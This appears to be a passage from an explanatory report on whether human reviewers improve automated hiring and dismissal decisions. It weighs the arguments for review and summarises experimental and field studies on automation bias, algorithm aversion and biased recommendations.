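The most familiar reason is that software makes mistakes, and a person may know something it missed. Crootof and colleagues describe three kinds of error a person might correct. The software may have a fact wrong, as when it overlooks the payroll applicant's certificate. Its conclusion may suit most people but not this one, as when a warehouse worker's rate drops because she spent the week training a colleague. Or it may have learned a bias, such as a penalty for years spent raising children, from accurate data.

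Michigan's unemployment agency once used a system called MIDAS to accuse people of fraud without human review. The system sent questionnaires to mailboxes that many of them didn't monitor, and began taking money from the wages and tax refunds of those who didn't answer. An audit later found that 93% of these accusations were wrong, compared with 44% where a person had reviewed the case. The reviewed cases may have differed in other ways, so review may not explain the whole gap. The 44% error rate also suggests that the reviewers did their job poorly.

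Critics of this argument point out that reviewers also make mistakes, and that an employer could often give the software the missing fact instead. If the warehouse system recorded training time, nobody would have to investigate the worker's low rate. Defenders of review reply that no employer can list in advance every fact that might matter, and that some facts emerge only when somebody asks. This reply is more convincing when a manager talks to the worker before deciding than when a recruiter reads the same résumé the software has already scored.

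### Do high stakes call for a reviewer?

If the purpose of human review is to correct mistakes, the fact that a decision could ruin someone justifies review only if the reviewer would improve the decision.

Human review reduces the number of errors only if the reviewer corrects more errors than they introduce. Suppose software gets 100 of 1,000 promotion decisions wrong, and a reviewer corrects half of those. If the reviewer also overturns 5% of the 900 correct decisions, they add 45 errors, and the total falls from 100 to 95. If they overturn 6%, they add 54 errors, and the total rises to 104.

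| Correct decisions overturned | Errors corrected | Errors added | If each error costs $1,000 | If each error costs $50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50 | 45 | Saves $5,000 | Saves $250,000 |
| 6% | 50 | 54 | Loses $4,000 | Loses $200,000 |

Higher stakes magnify the gain or loss from a review, but they can't turn a loss into a gain. They can justify paying for a review that works. If reviewing all 1,000 decisions costs $20,000, the reviewer in the first row is well worth paying for when each error costs $50,000, but not when each error costs $1,000.

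The stakes also matter when one kind of error is worse than the other. Suppose software recommends 100 dismissals, of which 20 are unjustified. A reviewer stops 10 of the unjustified dismissals, but also 16 of the 80 justified ones. The reviewer has added more errors than they corrected, but the review is worthwhile if wrongly firing someone is at least twice as bad as keeping a poor performer. However, an employer that only wants fewer dismissals can change the software's cut-off, so the reviewer adds value by identifying unjustified dismissals better than the new cut-off would.

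Even if the software never wrongly dismissed anyone, so that a reviewer had nothing to correct, some people would still want a human to decide.

### Rules and unusual cases

Software that scores people treats those with the same data identically, even if they differ in other ways. Binns (2022), in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, contrasts this with individual justice, the idea that each case should be assessed on its own merits, without comparing it to earlier cases or generalising from them. Binns argues that only human judgement can meaningfully serve this ideal.

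Finland's National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal took a similar view of lending, finding that statistics about other people were an inadequate basis for judging an individual's creditworthiness, according to *Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence and Automated Decision-Making* (2022). *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (2022) proposes that individuals have a right to be treated as exceptions to rules based on such statistics. Different rules also produce different scores, so an applicant rejected for her postcode under one rule might pass under another that ignores it.

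One objection is that people generalise too. A recruiter who distrusts gaps in employment judges each applicant by earlier ones, probably less consistently than a model would. Binns acknowledges that individual justice is in tension with consistency and non-discrimination, and warns that uneven use of human judgement can itself create inequities. A recruiter who reads only the top 50 résumés gives nobody else individual consideration. If the recruiter also excuses a gap spent travelling more readily than one spent caring for a parent, individual justice will favour people whose lives resemble the recruiter's.

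Defenders of human review can answer that a person can at least accept a reason that nobody foresaw. This was a clear difference when hiring software counted keywords. The difference is less clear now, because a language model can conduct an interview, ask about an employment gap and take an unexpected answer into account. Anyone who claims that only a person can do individual justice now has to explain what a person does with that answer that the model doesn't.

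### A chance to answer

Due process usually requires American governments to notify people and let them be heard before depriving them of life, liberty or property. Danielle Citron and Frank Pasquale argued in 2014 that people scored by automated systems should have similar procedural protections. In *The Right to Contest AI*, Kaminski and Urban (2021) call for an individual right to contest AI decisions, modelled on due process, in addition to rules for whole systems.

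On this view, a person who faces a serious loss should be able to learn the reasons for the decision, dispute them, and reach someone who can change the result. An explanation alone is not enough, because a worker who learns that she lost her job over a low scanning rate still needs someone to listen when she says the scanner was broken.

Kaminski and Urban classify rights to contest by whether the law sets precise rules or looser standards, and whether it focuses on procedure or also gives substantive rights. Colorado's 45-day limit for completing a review is a precise procedural rule, while its "commercially reasonable" condition is a loose standard. The EU's Platform Work Directive adds a substantive right by requiring platforms to correct decisions that infringed a worker's rights.

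Private employers can object that due process binds only governments, and that they can't hold a hearing for every applicant. The first objection is right about what the US Constitution requires, but it doesn't settle what is fair, since losing a job harms a worker as much when the employer is private. The second objection is stronger for hiring than for dismissal. A driver accused of fraud can deny it, but the payroll applicant ranked 400th may have nothing to deny, because the employer found no fault with her and merely preferred other people. To reach the top 50, she would have to show that she was better than 350 applicants she knows nothing about.

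A right to contest a decision doesn't depend on reviewers lowering the overall error rate, but they must be able to change the result, or the hearing is a pretence. The right doesn't automatically require a person to hear the appeal, since a second program could reconsider the case. Colorado's rules exclude that option, and defending the exclusion requires either evidence that people hear appeals better or a reason to value a human hearing for its own sake.

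### Dignity

One reason is that judging someone by machine alone may wrong her even if the result is right. European data-protection law has long reflected this idea, and Jones (2017) examines the idea's history in *The right to a human in the loop*. The legal scholar Lee Bygrave warned in 2001 that a person's "data shadow" could displace the person. The argument assumes that an important decision about someone expresses an attitude towards her, and that software can only treat her as an object with certain properties.

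Crootof and colleagues separate a strong form of the argument from a weak one. In the strong form, a decision shows respect simply because a person makes it. In the weak form, the person makes the decision less objectifying by doing something useful, such as considering the circumstances or letting the worker reply.

Tal Zarsky, another legal scholar, has called the strong view "neo-Luddite" and "anachronistic". Zarsky thinks that assurances of precision, effectiveness and non-discrimination also serve dignity, which would make a well-tested program more respectful than a manager's hunch. A defender of the strong view could reply that a prejudiced manager does insult a worker, but that being judged by a machine may be a separate insult.

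The strong form is still hard to accept when the manager signs 40 dismissals without opening a file, because if respect consists in attention, a signature doesn't supply it. The weak form avoids this problem, but largely by relying on the arguments about unusual cases and hearings. Dignity most clearly adds a separate reason when neither of those arguments applies. An employee of ten years may have no new facts and no grounds for appeal, and still reasonably feel that somebody owed her a conversation before she lost her job. It is harder to say the same of the thousandth applicant for a job, since most employers would have sent that person a form letter long before they had software.

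This argument doesn't rest on accuracy, so it can justify a less accurate process. If software wrongly dismissed two workers in 100 and managers who met them wrongly dismissed three, the meetings would lead to one more wrongful dismissal per 100 workers. An employer can avoid this by letting managers cancel dismissals the software recommends but not add new ones. The meetings then can't increase the number of wrongful dismissals and may reduce it, though the employer may keep some people it had good reason to dismiss.

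### Responsibility without control

Someone should answer for a decision that damages a person's life, but a manager who can say "the system did it" may escape blame. Crootof and colleagues accept that a reviewer can fairly bear responsibility if they have the power, information, judgement and time to make the final decision.

Reviewers often have little control over the automated systems they oversee. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how people blame the human operator in such cases. The term compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The operator takes the blame, which protects the technology and the people who designed, bought or managed it.

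One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. The operators shut off pumps that should have kept running because they had no direct reading of the cooling water in the steam generators and relied on a misleading indicator. Managers had ignored a recurring fault in the filters, but newspapers mainly reported human error. In 2018, one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The software had failed to recognise her, and Uber's system had disabled the car's own emergency braking. Within days, the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges.

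Elish doesn't claim that the human operator always takes the blame. When a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the public blamed the software, partly because months of investigation had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. Elish expects people to become crumple zones mostly after sudden, well-publicised accidents. A wrongful rejection is neither, so a recruiter is unlikely to be named in the news, but they could still be blamed inside the company or in court.

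Wagner's *Liable, but Not in Control?* uses the term "quasi-automation" for systems that include a person only as a rubber stamp. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) classifies the ways such arrangements fail and finds that the causes are often outside the person's control. It urges lawmakers to assign responsibility accordingly, to avoid "scapegoating". A recruiter who has four seconds per case shouldn't be held responsible for 950 rejections in the same way as a manager who has an afternoon to decide one dismissal.

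This objection weakens the argument for review more than it may seem to. Title VII already makes an employer liable for a discriminatory test, whether or not anyone reviewed the results. A legislator who wants someone to answer for automated decisions can hold the company liable and have it name a senior official for each system. In Mobley's case, by contrast, Workday can argue that the responsibility lies elsewhere because recruiters were involved.

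### Limiting managers' power

The arguments so far could also apply to loans or benefits. In a workplace, the employer using the software also gives workers orders and pays their wages. Software lets the employer watch, rate and penalise workers at very little cost per head, and lets managers present their own choices as the system's output.

Jeremias Adams-Prassl, a labour lawyer at Oxford, and several co-authors argued in 2023 that algorithmic management widens the gap between what employers and workers know, and removes human agency from management. They proposed several limits on employers, including a ban on fully automated dismissals, a right to meaningful review afterwards, and duties to consult workers before introducing a system and to assess its impact.

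However, the reviewer usually works for the employer. Crootof and colleagues note that some reviewers are so embedded in an organisation's culture that adding them is very unlikely to change the organisation's preferred outcome. A site manager with an output target, for example, may welcome every dismissal the system suggests.

But even a loyal reviewer takes time, which Crootof and colleagues call friction. If a warehouse system flags 100 people a month and each hearing takes two hours, dismissing all of them takes 200 hours of managers' time. The firm then has a reason to ask whether its targets are sensible. A reviewer limits the employer's power more directly if the employer may not punish them for disagreeing, as under the Platform Work Directive. A union or works council that can challenge the targets may limit that power more than any reviewer of single cases.

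Some people who defend human review also benefit from it. Crootof and colleagues observe that professionals often present protecting their jobs as a concern for accuracy. Recruiters may be right that they catch what software misses, but they would have reason to say so whether or not it was true.

### A different reviewer for each argument

The next table matches each argument to the role it implies. The matches and the last column are inferences from the arguments, though Crootof and colleagues also note that the powers a person needs depend on their role. In their account, a person who corrects errors must be able to change the result, while one who only justifies the result needs insight into the decision but no power to change it. A person who is there to take the blame may need neither.

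| Argument | Role | What the reviewer needs | Must review make decisions more accurate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting mistakes | Corrective | Facts missing from the software's data, and power to change the result | Yes |
| Unusual cases | Corrective, for the particular situation | Time to learn the circumstances, and discretion to depart from the rule | In the unusual cases, though not necessarily on average |
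| A chance to answer | Justificatory and corrective | The grounds for the decision, an open mind, and power to change the result | No |
| Dignity | Dignitary | Real attention to the person | No |
| Responsibility | Accountability | Control that matches the blame | No |
| Limiting managers' power | Friction | Time for each case, and preferably independence from the manager concerned | No |

These reviewers can be different people. An analyst with pass rates for thousands of applicants is best placed to find a penalty for employment gaps, but will never speak to any of those applicants. A worker about to lose her job may want to talk to a manager who knows her, but that manager may be the one who set her targets. If the law requires only "human review", an employer can choose the cheapest kind, which is probably someone who clicks a button to approve the automated decision.

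No single measure is likely to satisfy all six arguments. Kaminski's *Binary Governance* (2019) reached much the same conclusion after sorting concerns about automated decisions into dignity, justification and practical harms such as error and bias. It proposed combining individual rights with regulation of whole systems.

### What job seekers prefer

If applicants wanted human review only to correct mistakes, they should care about it more when the software makes more mistakes. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, tested this with 1,919 American job seekers recruited online. Each made eight choices between two hiring systems. The researchers randomly varied six features of the systems to estimate how much each affected the choice. The table gives the resulting increases in the probability that a job seeker chose a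 system.

| Change to the hiring system | Increase, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| AI suggests and a human decides, instead of AI alone | 28.7 |
| AI screens first and a human decides among those who pass, instead of AI alone | 25.7 |
| Wrongful rejections of qualified applicants fall from 30% to 10% | 28.5 |
| A rejected applicant can have a human review the case | 15.6 |
| An applicant can ask for a human evaluation from the start | 12.9 |
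| The employer gives a meaningful explanation | 12.8 |
| An independent auditor checks for bias | 6.8 |

Having a human decide was worth about as much to job seekers as cutting wrongful rejections by two-thirds. The value of a review after rejection rose by an estimated 0.1 points between error rates of 10% and 30%, well within the five points that the researchers had decided in advance to treat as negligible. The advantage of human involvement was 28.5 points at a 10% error rate, 28.9 at 20% and 23.9 at 30%. It didn't grow with the error rate, but the drop at 30% was not significant under an alternative statistical model.

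These results count against the idea that applicants want review only to fix errors, but they don't show that applicants value it purely for its own sake. The experiment never offered a system without errors, and job seekers may have assumed that an employer with bad software would also run bad appeals. The choices were hypothetical, reviews involved no delay or effort, and the sample didn't represent all job seekers.

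Other studies, which Wang and colleagues summarise, mostly agree but suggest that the details matter. Lavanchy and colleagues (2023) found that applicants rated fully algorithmic hiring as less fair than hiring with human involvement, with performance held constant. In a loan scenario, Yurrita and colleagues (2023) found that people valued explanations and the chance to contest a decision, but that adding a human supervisor didn't affect how fair they thought the decision was. Lyons and colleagues (2022) found that the type and speed of a review mattered more to rejected borrowers than who conducted it.

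Job seekers also may not consider what the human would see. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, participants preferred a human deciding after AI suggestions to a human deciding after AI screening by only three points, and the margin didn't grow as wrongful rejections became more common. Yet only the first arrangement lets a person see the applications that the software would reject. An employer could probably reassure many applicants by promising that a human makes the final decision, even if nobody reads most of their résumés.

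## Do human reviewers correct the software's mistakes?

Reviewers can fail to improve on the software's decisions in three ways. They can follow wrong advice, which is automation bias, as when a recruiter confirms the payroll applicant's rejection without noticing her certificate. They can reject right advice, which researchers often call algorithm aversion, as when a recruiter acts on a hunch and drops a candidate who earned a high score. They can also override the software selectively, as when a recruiter excuses employment gaps in men but not in women, which adds a bias the software may not have had.

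One recruiter can show all of these failures in an afternoon, and a count of overrides wouldn't reveal any of them. To measure them, researchers have to know the correct decisions or control the software's bias themselves, and both are much easier in an experiment than in a real company.

### Equal candidates and biased recommendations

*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people resist racially biased recommendations. It analysed the choices of 528 Americans recruited through Prolific, an online research platform. Participants read a job description and five résumés, and had four minutes to choose three candidates to interview. Two candidates were White and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, and other people had rated these four candidates' work histories about equally good. The fifth candidate's experience was in a different occupation. Participants chose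 that candidate in 15% of trials, so some participants probably weren't reading closely. The researchers discarded those trials.

Anyone who chose three of the four good candidates had to take two from one racial group and one from the other. The researchers simulated the AI's recommendations, which let them set the amount of bias. The table gives their estimates for high-status jobs, such as nurse practitioner and construction manager.

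| Recommendations | How often they favoured White candidates | How often participants chose mostly White candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | n/a | 49% |
| Neutral | Equal treatment | 49% |
| Moderate bias towards White candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Moderate bias towards other candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias towards White candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Severe bias towards other candidates | 0% | 9% |

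Participants showed no significant racial preference of their own, but they copied moderate bias almost exactly and resisted severe bias only slightly. The moderate bias towards White candidates was realistic because the researchers had measured it in three language models' résumé rankings.

The software influenced even participants who rated its recommendations as poor. When it was severely biased against White candidates, these participants were about 45 percentage points less likely to choose mostly White candidates. Previous hiring experience made no significant difference in an exploratory analysis. Some participants first took an implicit association test, a word-sorting task that employers use in bias training. Their choices seemed to depend less on racial stereotypes, by about 13 points, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant.

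The experiment is better evidence about bias than about mistakes. The four good candidates were equally qualified, so a participant who used the recommendation to break a tie did not choose anyone unsuitable. The harm appears only over many choices, and each participant made just four.

The researchers used a laboratory setting partly because they could rarely get data on real hiring, according to the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025). In Brookings' *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions*, they argue that rules requiring a human in the loop don't adequately address the problem. Their results support this claim for group bias, but don't show that a reviewer would miss an error visible in a single file, such as an overlooked certificate.

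### Professionals who ignored the advice

Online participants might care less than professionals do. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, with money at stake (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, 2024).

The researchers had 528 members of the public add up numbers for five minutes, and trained software to predict who would do well. The HR professionals then saw 12 pairs of these people and chose whom to "hire" from each pair, knowing each person's gender, age, nationality, education, income and interview score. They earned more if the person they hired had solved more sums. The bankers made similar choices about whom to lend to, and earned more if the borrower repaid more.

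A third of the professionals decided alone. Another third received advice from a "fair" AI, which ignored gender and nationality. The rest received advice from a "generic" AI, which used both, strongly favouring men and somewhat favouring Germans. The researchers told the professionals which AI was advising them, and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

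The professionals mostly ignored both the fair and the generic AI. Even when the AI graded one applicant two points above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, when chance would give 50%. Most would have earned significantly more by following the AI every time, and as a group they earned no more with its help than without it. This is algorithm aversion, and the warning about discrimination didn't make it stronger, since the professionals followed the two AIs equally often.

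But the software's bias still affected their decisions, even though they ignored most of its advice. Professionals who decided alone slightly favoured women. With the fair AI this preference disappeared, and with the generic AI it became a preference for men. The generic AI also led to discrimination against Italians. An employer therefore can't assume that reviewers who often override the software have kept its bias out of their decisions. Advice that shifts every choice slightly in the same direction can have a large total effect, even if reviewers often disagree with it.

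Gaudeul and colleagues also conclude that the professionals overrode the fair AI to suit their own preferences and followed the generic AI more readily when it matched them. Before making their choices, the professionals had said which kinds of applicant they preferred, and both Germans and Italians tended to prefer applicants of their own nationality. But these preferences influenced their choices about equally in all three groups, with or without AI. The AI doesn't seem to have made the professionals more or less selective, and the fair AI failed to reduce bias by nationality.

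The researchers also interviewed 13 of the professionals, who said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness. They wanted clearer guidance on when to override the software, and feedback on whether their decisions had been right. The EU Policy Lab (2025), which belongs to the same research centre, concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it.

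The professionals saw the same six characteristics that the generic AI used, so they had no information that the software lacked. In the interviews, they said their strength was judging a person's particular situation, which they could not do in the experiment. The experiment is therefore a better test of reviewers who reread the same form, as many recruiters do, than of reviewers who talk to the applicant.

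### Recruiters with better and worse software

Reviewers may also pay less attention when they think the software is good. *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (Dell'Acqua, 2022) tested this with 181 freelance recruiters, who received their usual rates, averaging about $40 an hour, and a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. Each recruiter judged from each of 44 applications for a software engineering job whether the applicant's mathematical ability was above a threshold. The applications came from an international survey that had tested people's maths, so Dell'Acqua knew the right answers.

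A quarter of the recruiters worked without AI. The others received recommendations that were right about 75%, about 85% or 100% of the time, and were told roughly how accurate their AI was. They practised on 12 applications with feedback before the 32 that counted. The table's figures for the groups with AI are the results of the group without AI plus the estimated effects.

| Accuracy of the AI | Accuracy of the recruiters | Seconds per application |
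|---|---|---|
| No AI | 72.3% | 20 |
| 75% | 75.4% | 30 |
| 85% | 74.4% | 19 |
| 100% | 84.8% | 19 |

In this study, recruiters with the better AI did slightly better than recruiters with no AI, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. The one-point gap between the 75% and 85% groups could also easily be chance, and it was only borderline significant on a second measure, which gave recruiters more credit for being confident when they were right. Yet people often retell the study as proof that better AI makes recruiters worse. For example, Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, quotes Ethan Mollick's claim in a popular book that recruiters with the better AI did worse than those with worse AI or none.

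The evidence on attention is stronger. Recruiters with the weaker AI spent about ten seconds longer on each application than those without AI, while recruiters with the better AI spent no extra time. Time pressure doesn't seem to explain the difference. Dell'Acqua paid recruiters for an hour, which allowed about 80 seconds per application, minus time for instructions and a questionnaire, and even the slower group used only 30 seconds.

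Collins points out that the recruiters' main failure was overriding the AI too often. Someone who accepted every recommendation from the better AI would have been right 85% of the time, but the recruiters were right only 74% of the time. With the weaker AI, their overrides added about as many errors as they removed. Recruiters with the perfect AI had read that it was right in more than 99% of cases, yet they overrode it about 15% of the time and were wrong every time they did.

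The perfect AI raised accuracy by 17 points among recruiters with less HR experience but by only 11 among those with more, apparently because the experienced recruiters relied more on their own judgement. This seemed to help when the AI was weak. An employer that appoints its most senior recruiter as reviewer may therefore see more overrides but no improvement in their quality.

Collins also doubts that the accuracy result would replicate. The instructions described the two imperfect AIs with different words as well as different percentages. One had performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, while the other had performed "well" and made "some". We can't tell whether recruiters reacted to the software's quality or to this wording. Collins is more optimistic that the effect on time would replicate.

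### Managers who overrode a job test

In these experiments the reviewers had little or no information beyond what the software used. Real managers usually meet the candidates, which ought to make their overrides better. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2017), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied such managers at 15 firms that hired for simple service jobs, similar to data entry or call-centre work.

The firms introduced an online test of skills, personality and job fit. An algorithm graded each applicant green, yellow or red, and managers could use or ignore the grade. Workers hired with the test stayed just over 25% longer, after adjustment for differences between places and periods. The gain was about 15% in an earlier version of the study, summarised in NBER's *Testing versus Manager Discretion in Hiring*, so the grades contained useful information by either estimate.

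The researchers then examined the overrides, using records of about 91,000 people hired by 445 managers after testing began. They counted an exception whenever a manager hired a yellow applicant while a green one went unhired, or hired a red applicant while a yellow or green one went unhired. On average, managers made about 22% of the exceptions they could have made, and some made far more than others.

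Hoffman and colleagues found that managers who made more exceptions to the test's recommendations hired workers who left sooner, even after the researchers controlled for applicants' test grades. If managers had made exceptions only when an interview revealed something important, these managers should have hired better people. Some exceptions may have been right, but the result suggests that the good ones didn't make up for the bad ones, even though the managers had met the candidates.

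Two weaknesses in the data could exaggerate this result. The researchers saw who was hired but not who received an offer, so a manager whose green applicants all turned down the job would look like one who preferred yellow applicants. Managers also weren't randomly assigned to make more or fewer exceptions, so some may have made more because their green applicants happened to be weak in ways the test missed. The researchers compared managers at the same location and controlled for local unemployment to reduce these problems, but couldn't eliminate them.

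Length of stay may also not measure what the managers wanted. It was a sensible measure for these firms because the records covered every worker, and half of those who left did so within 99 days, several weeks of which were paid training. But a manager might knowingly hire someone likely to leave early because that person works fast, is pleasant to customers or can start on Monday. The last reason could matter a good deal, since NBER describes filling vacancies as the managers' primary duty. Staying is also not always a sign of quality, since a capable worker may leave for a better job while a less capable one stays because nobody else is hiring.

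Hoffman and colleagues checked one of these possibilities. For about a quarter of the hires, they had figures on output per hour, such as calls handled, and found no evidence that exceptions led to higher output. So the managers probably weren't choosing people who would leave sooner but work faster. Output figures don't measure kindness to customers or show whether a manager wanted to give somebody a second chance. The workers also did their tasks alone, so the study leaves out much of what managers look for when filling other jobs, such as how well a candidate would work with a team.

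### Recruiters who made a shortlist fairer

The clearest example of helpful review comes from Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal. Its recruiters search a database of more than 180,000 CVs for people to contact about a vacancy. Since 2023, software has recommended 100 candidates before they search, which they can check or skip. Kaya, who works for Jobindex, and Bogers analysed 58,765 vacancies from April 2023 to July 2025 in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026).

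They compared selection rates for the women and men in the database, using the same kind of ratio as the four-fifths rule.

| How candidates were selected | Ratio of women's rate to men's |
|---|---|
| Software's top recommendations, with no review | 0.70 |
| Recruiters who skipped the recommendations | 0.81 |
| Recruiters who checked the recommendations, all contacts | 0.85 |
| – contacts chosen from the recommended list | 0.79 |
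| – contacts found in their own search afterwards | 0.88 |

The top recommendations would fail the four-fifths test, but the people recruiters contacted after checking the list would pass it. Recruiters improved the balance when they chose from the list and again when they searched for more candidates. The balance also tended to improve as they looked more closely, from the CVs that appeared on their screens to those they opened and those they acted on.

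Kaya and Bogers conclude that recruiters and software together did better than either alone. The comparison with the software is fairly convincing, because recruiters produced a better ratio than its top recommendations for the same vacancies. The comparison with unaided recruiters is weaker, because recruiters chose when to check the list, partly according to the industry and how hard the job seemed to fill. The software's top recommendations had a ratio of 0.71 for the vacancies where recruiters checked the list, against 0.70 overall, which implies roughly 0.68 where they skipped it. Much of the gap between 0.85 and 0.81 may therefore have existed before any recruiter looked at a recommendation.

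A more balanced list isn't necessarily a better one, and Jobindex doesn't know who was eventually hired. But vacancies with more balanced lists had slightly more positive replies from candidates, so the replies give no sign that the candidates on those lists were less suitable. Results also varied a good deal around the average. Recruiters still favoured men in about 85% of the 87 job categories, compared with the CVs available in each field.

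These recruiters did better than the participants in the American experiment, perhaps because Jobindex hides names, photos and gender from them, which makes it harder to favour one sex deliberately. It may also have helped that they could look for people the software had missed, which a reviewer who only approves a shortlist can't do.

### How the hiring studies compare

The next table sets out the conditions in each study. A reviewer's "own information" means anything relevant that the software didn't have.

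| Study | Professionals? | Own information? | Real stakes? | Enough time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson and colleagues | No | No | No, a fixed payment for imaginary vacancies | About a minute per qualified candidate |
| Gaudeul and colleagues | Yes | No | A few euros for themselves and the person chosen | No time limit described |
| Dell'Acqua | Yes, freelancers | Little, if any | Wages and a bonus, but no real vacancy | Yes, though they used little of it |
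| Hoffman and colleagues | Yes | Yes, from interviews | Yes | Not measured |
| Kaya and Bogers | Yes | They could search for other candidates | Yes | Less in busy periods |

The studies differ on which failure is most common. Wilson's participants followed almost all of the software's recommendations, while Gaudeul's professionals followed almost none. One likely reason is that Wilson's participants had no grounds for preferring one good candidate to another, whereas Gaudeul's professionals saw applicants who differed in six visible ways and had just written down which differences they cared about. Reviewers seem to defer to the software when they have no opinion and to override it when they have one, whether or not that opinion is sound.

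This also explains how a reviewer can add bias without intending to. If a recruiter has firm views about career gaps and none about typing tests, they will override the software on gaps and defer to it on typing, so the final decisions will combine the recruiter's biases with the software's.

Research outside hiring has found similar results. In *Disparate Interactions* (2019), Ben Green and Yiling Chen asked online workers to predict whether criminal defendants would fail to appear in court or be arrested again before trial. All the workers saw the defendants' records, and some also saw a risk score. Those who saw the score predicted less accurately than the score alone. They also used it unevenly, which raised their risk predictions for Black defendants and lowered them for white ones. This is selective override, though the workers weren't judges and their predictions didn't affect anyone's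 freedom.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. The losses were concentrated in tasks that involved making decisions. The combination beat both when people alone were more accurate than the AI, but adding a person made the results worse when the AI was more accurate.

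Dell'Acqua's recruiters fit this pattern: they were less accurate than the AI that was 85% accurate, and they lowered its accuracy. The pattern may also explain why interviewing candidates didn't make the managers' overrides successful. Extra information helps only if the reviewer can tell when it is more reliable than the software's, and an impression from an interview may feel more reliable than it is.

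None of the hiring studies used a 2026 language model, which can write a fluent justification for each recommendation and answer a reviewer's questions about it. Such a model may make fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones could be harder to spot. The professionals in Gaudeul's study saw a column of plus and minus signs showing how each characteristic had affected the grade, and still mostly made their own decisions. A well-argued paragraph is more persuasive than that, so reviewers may not ignore current models as readily.

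### From screening to appeals

A person who reviews an appeal does a rather different job from the people in these studies. In Colorado, reviewers must have training and look at the primary evidence, and the applicant may supply facts that neither the software nor the first recruiter had. None of the studies tested this combination, so their results apply only partly to appeals.

One advantage of appeals is that the reviewer sees a higher share of wrong rejections if people with good grounds are more likely to appeal. Suppose a reviewer corrects half of the wrong rejections they look at and mistakenly reverses 10% of the right ones. If they review 1,000 rejections, of which 100 are wrong, they correct 50 errors and make 90 new ones. If they review only 50 appeals, of which 20 are from people who were wrongly rejected, they correct ten errors and make three new ones.

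That depends on people knowing whether they have good grounds, as a driver wrongly accused of fraud does. In the Texas survey of platform workers, nearly half of those deactivated said the platform had later cleared them, which is the nearest thing to evidence that reviewing such cases can find mistakes. The payroll applicant, however, may not know whether the software overlooked her certificate or merely ranked her below other people. If it merely ranked her lower, there is no specific error to find, and the reviewer has to compare résumés, as in the experiments.

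The result from the job-test study should worry anyone designing an appeal, because those managers also had information of their own, though much of it was probably impressions. A reviewer who reverses a rejection because the applicant came across well on the phone is doing what the managers did, and may well do no better. By contrast, if a reviewer reverses a dismissal because the scanner was broken, a colleague could verify the reason.

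Automation bias will probably take a different form in appeals. A reviewer with an afternoon to read one file is less likely to skim it than a recruiter with 950 files. But as software improves, fewer appeals deserve to succeed, and a reviewer who has upheld the last 40 decisions may expect to uphold the next. The reviewer also knows that the employer has already decided against the person appealing, and may want to defend that decision or avoid embarrassing a colleague. The professionals in Gaudeul's study had neither of these reasons to side with the employer, but still said they put the company's interests first.

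Appeals could easily make selective override worse. They let applicants explain themselves, which helps people who write well or whose lives the reviewer finds familiar. With only a few appeals a month, it would take a long time to notice if men's explanations succeeded more often than women's.

Employers can't tell from the reversal rate alone whether reviewers are correcting the software's mistakes. If a company reverses 5% of its rejections on appeal, the software could be excellent or the reviewers could be deferring to it, and if it reverses 40%, the software could be poor or the reviewers lenient. To find out which, someone would have to track how the people who won their appeals did in the job, and have a second reviewer decide a sample of the same cases without seeing the score or the first outcome.

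## What is the case against requiring human review?

Critics of mandatory human review dispute the assumption that adding a person does more good than harm. They argue that people may make worse decisions than the software, that a review rule may make bad software look acceptable, and that review takes time and money that could protect people better in other ways.

### Software as interviewer and judge

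Some of the best field evidence that software can do part of a recruiter's job comes from call-centre hiring in the Philippines. Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, studied a recruitment company that fills entry-level customer service jobs for large American and European clients. Of the 70,884 applications it received between March and June 2025, 67,056 were eligible. The experiment randomly assigned 40,103 of the eligible applications to an interview with an AI voice agent, 13,557 to an interview with a human recruiter, and the rest to a choice between the two. The voice agent and the recruiters followed the same question guide.

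| Share of applications | Human interviewer | AI interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Led to a job offer | 8.70% | 9.73% |
| Led to a started job | 5.63% | 6.62% |
| Led to at least a month in the job | 4.62% | 5.42% |

The AI group did better by 12%, 18% and 17% respectively, so about eight more applicants per 1,000 were still at work after a month. Almost half the company's recruiters had predicted lower retention. In a 2026 revision of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel also report no decline in the productivity of the people hired. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of research on AI recruitment, calls this outcome evidence "unusually direct".

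The AI interviews were more thorough. Half of them covered at least ten of the 14 possible topics, compared with a quarter of the human ones, partly because recruiters more often ended an interview early when an applicant failed a requirement. But the voice agent broke down in 7% of interviews, and in another 5% the applicant refused to talk to it.

However, in every group a human recruiter decided whether to make an offer, after reviewing the interview and the applicant's scores on a standardised test. The experiment is therefore good evidence against requiring human interviewers, but it doesn't test whether humans make worse hiring decisions than software. Some of the gain may have come from separating the interview from the hiring decision. When the AI conducted the interview, recruiters gave it less weight than they gave their own interviews, and gave more weight to the language test.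 An employer could get the same separation by having one recruiter interview and another decide.

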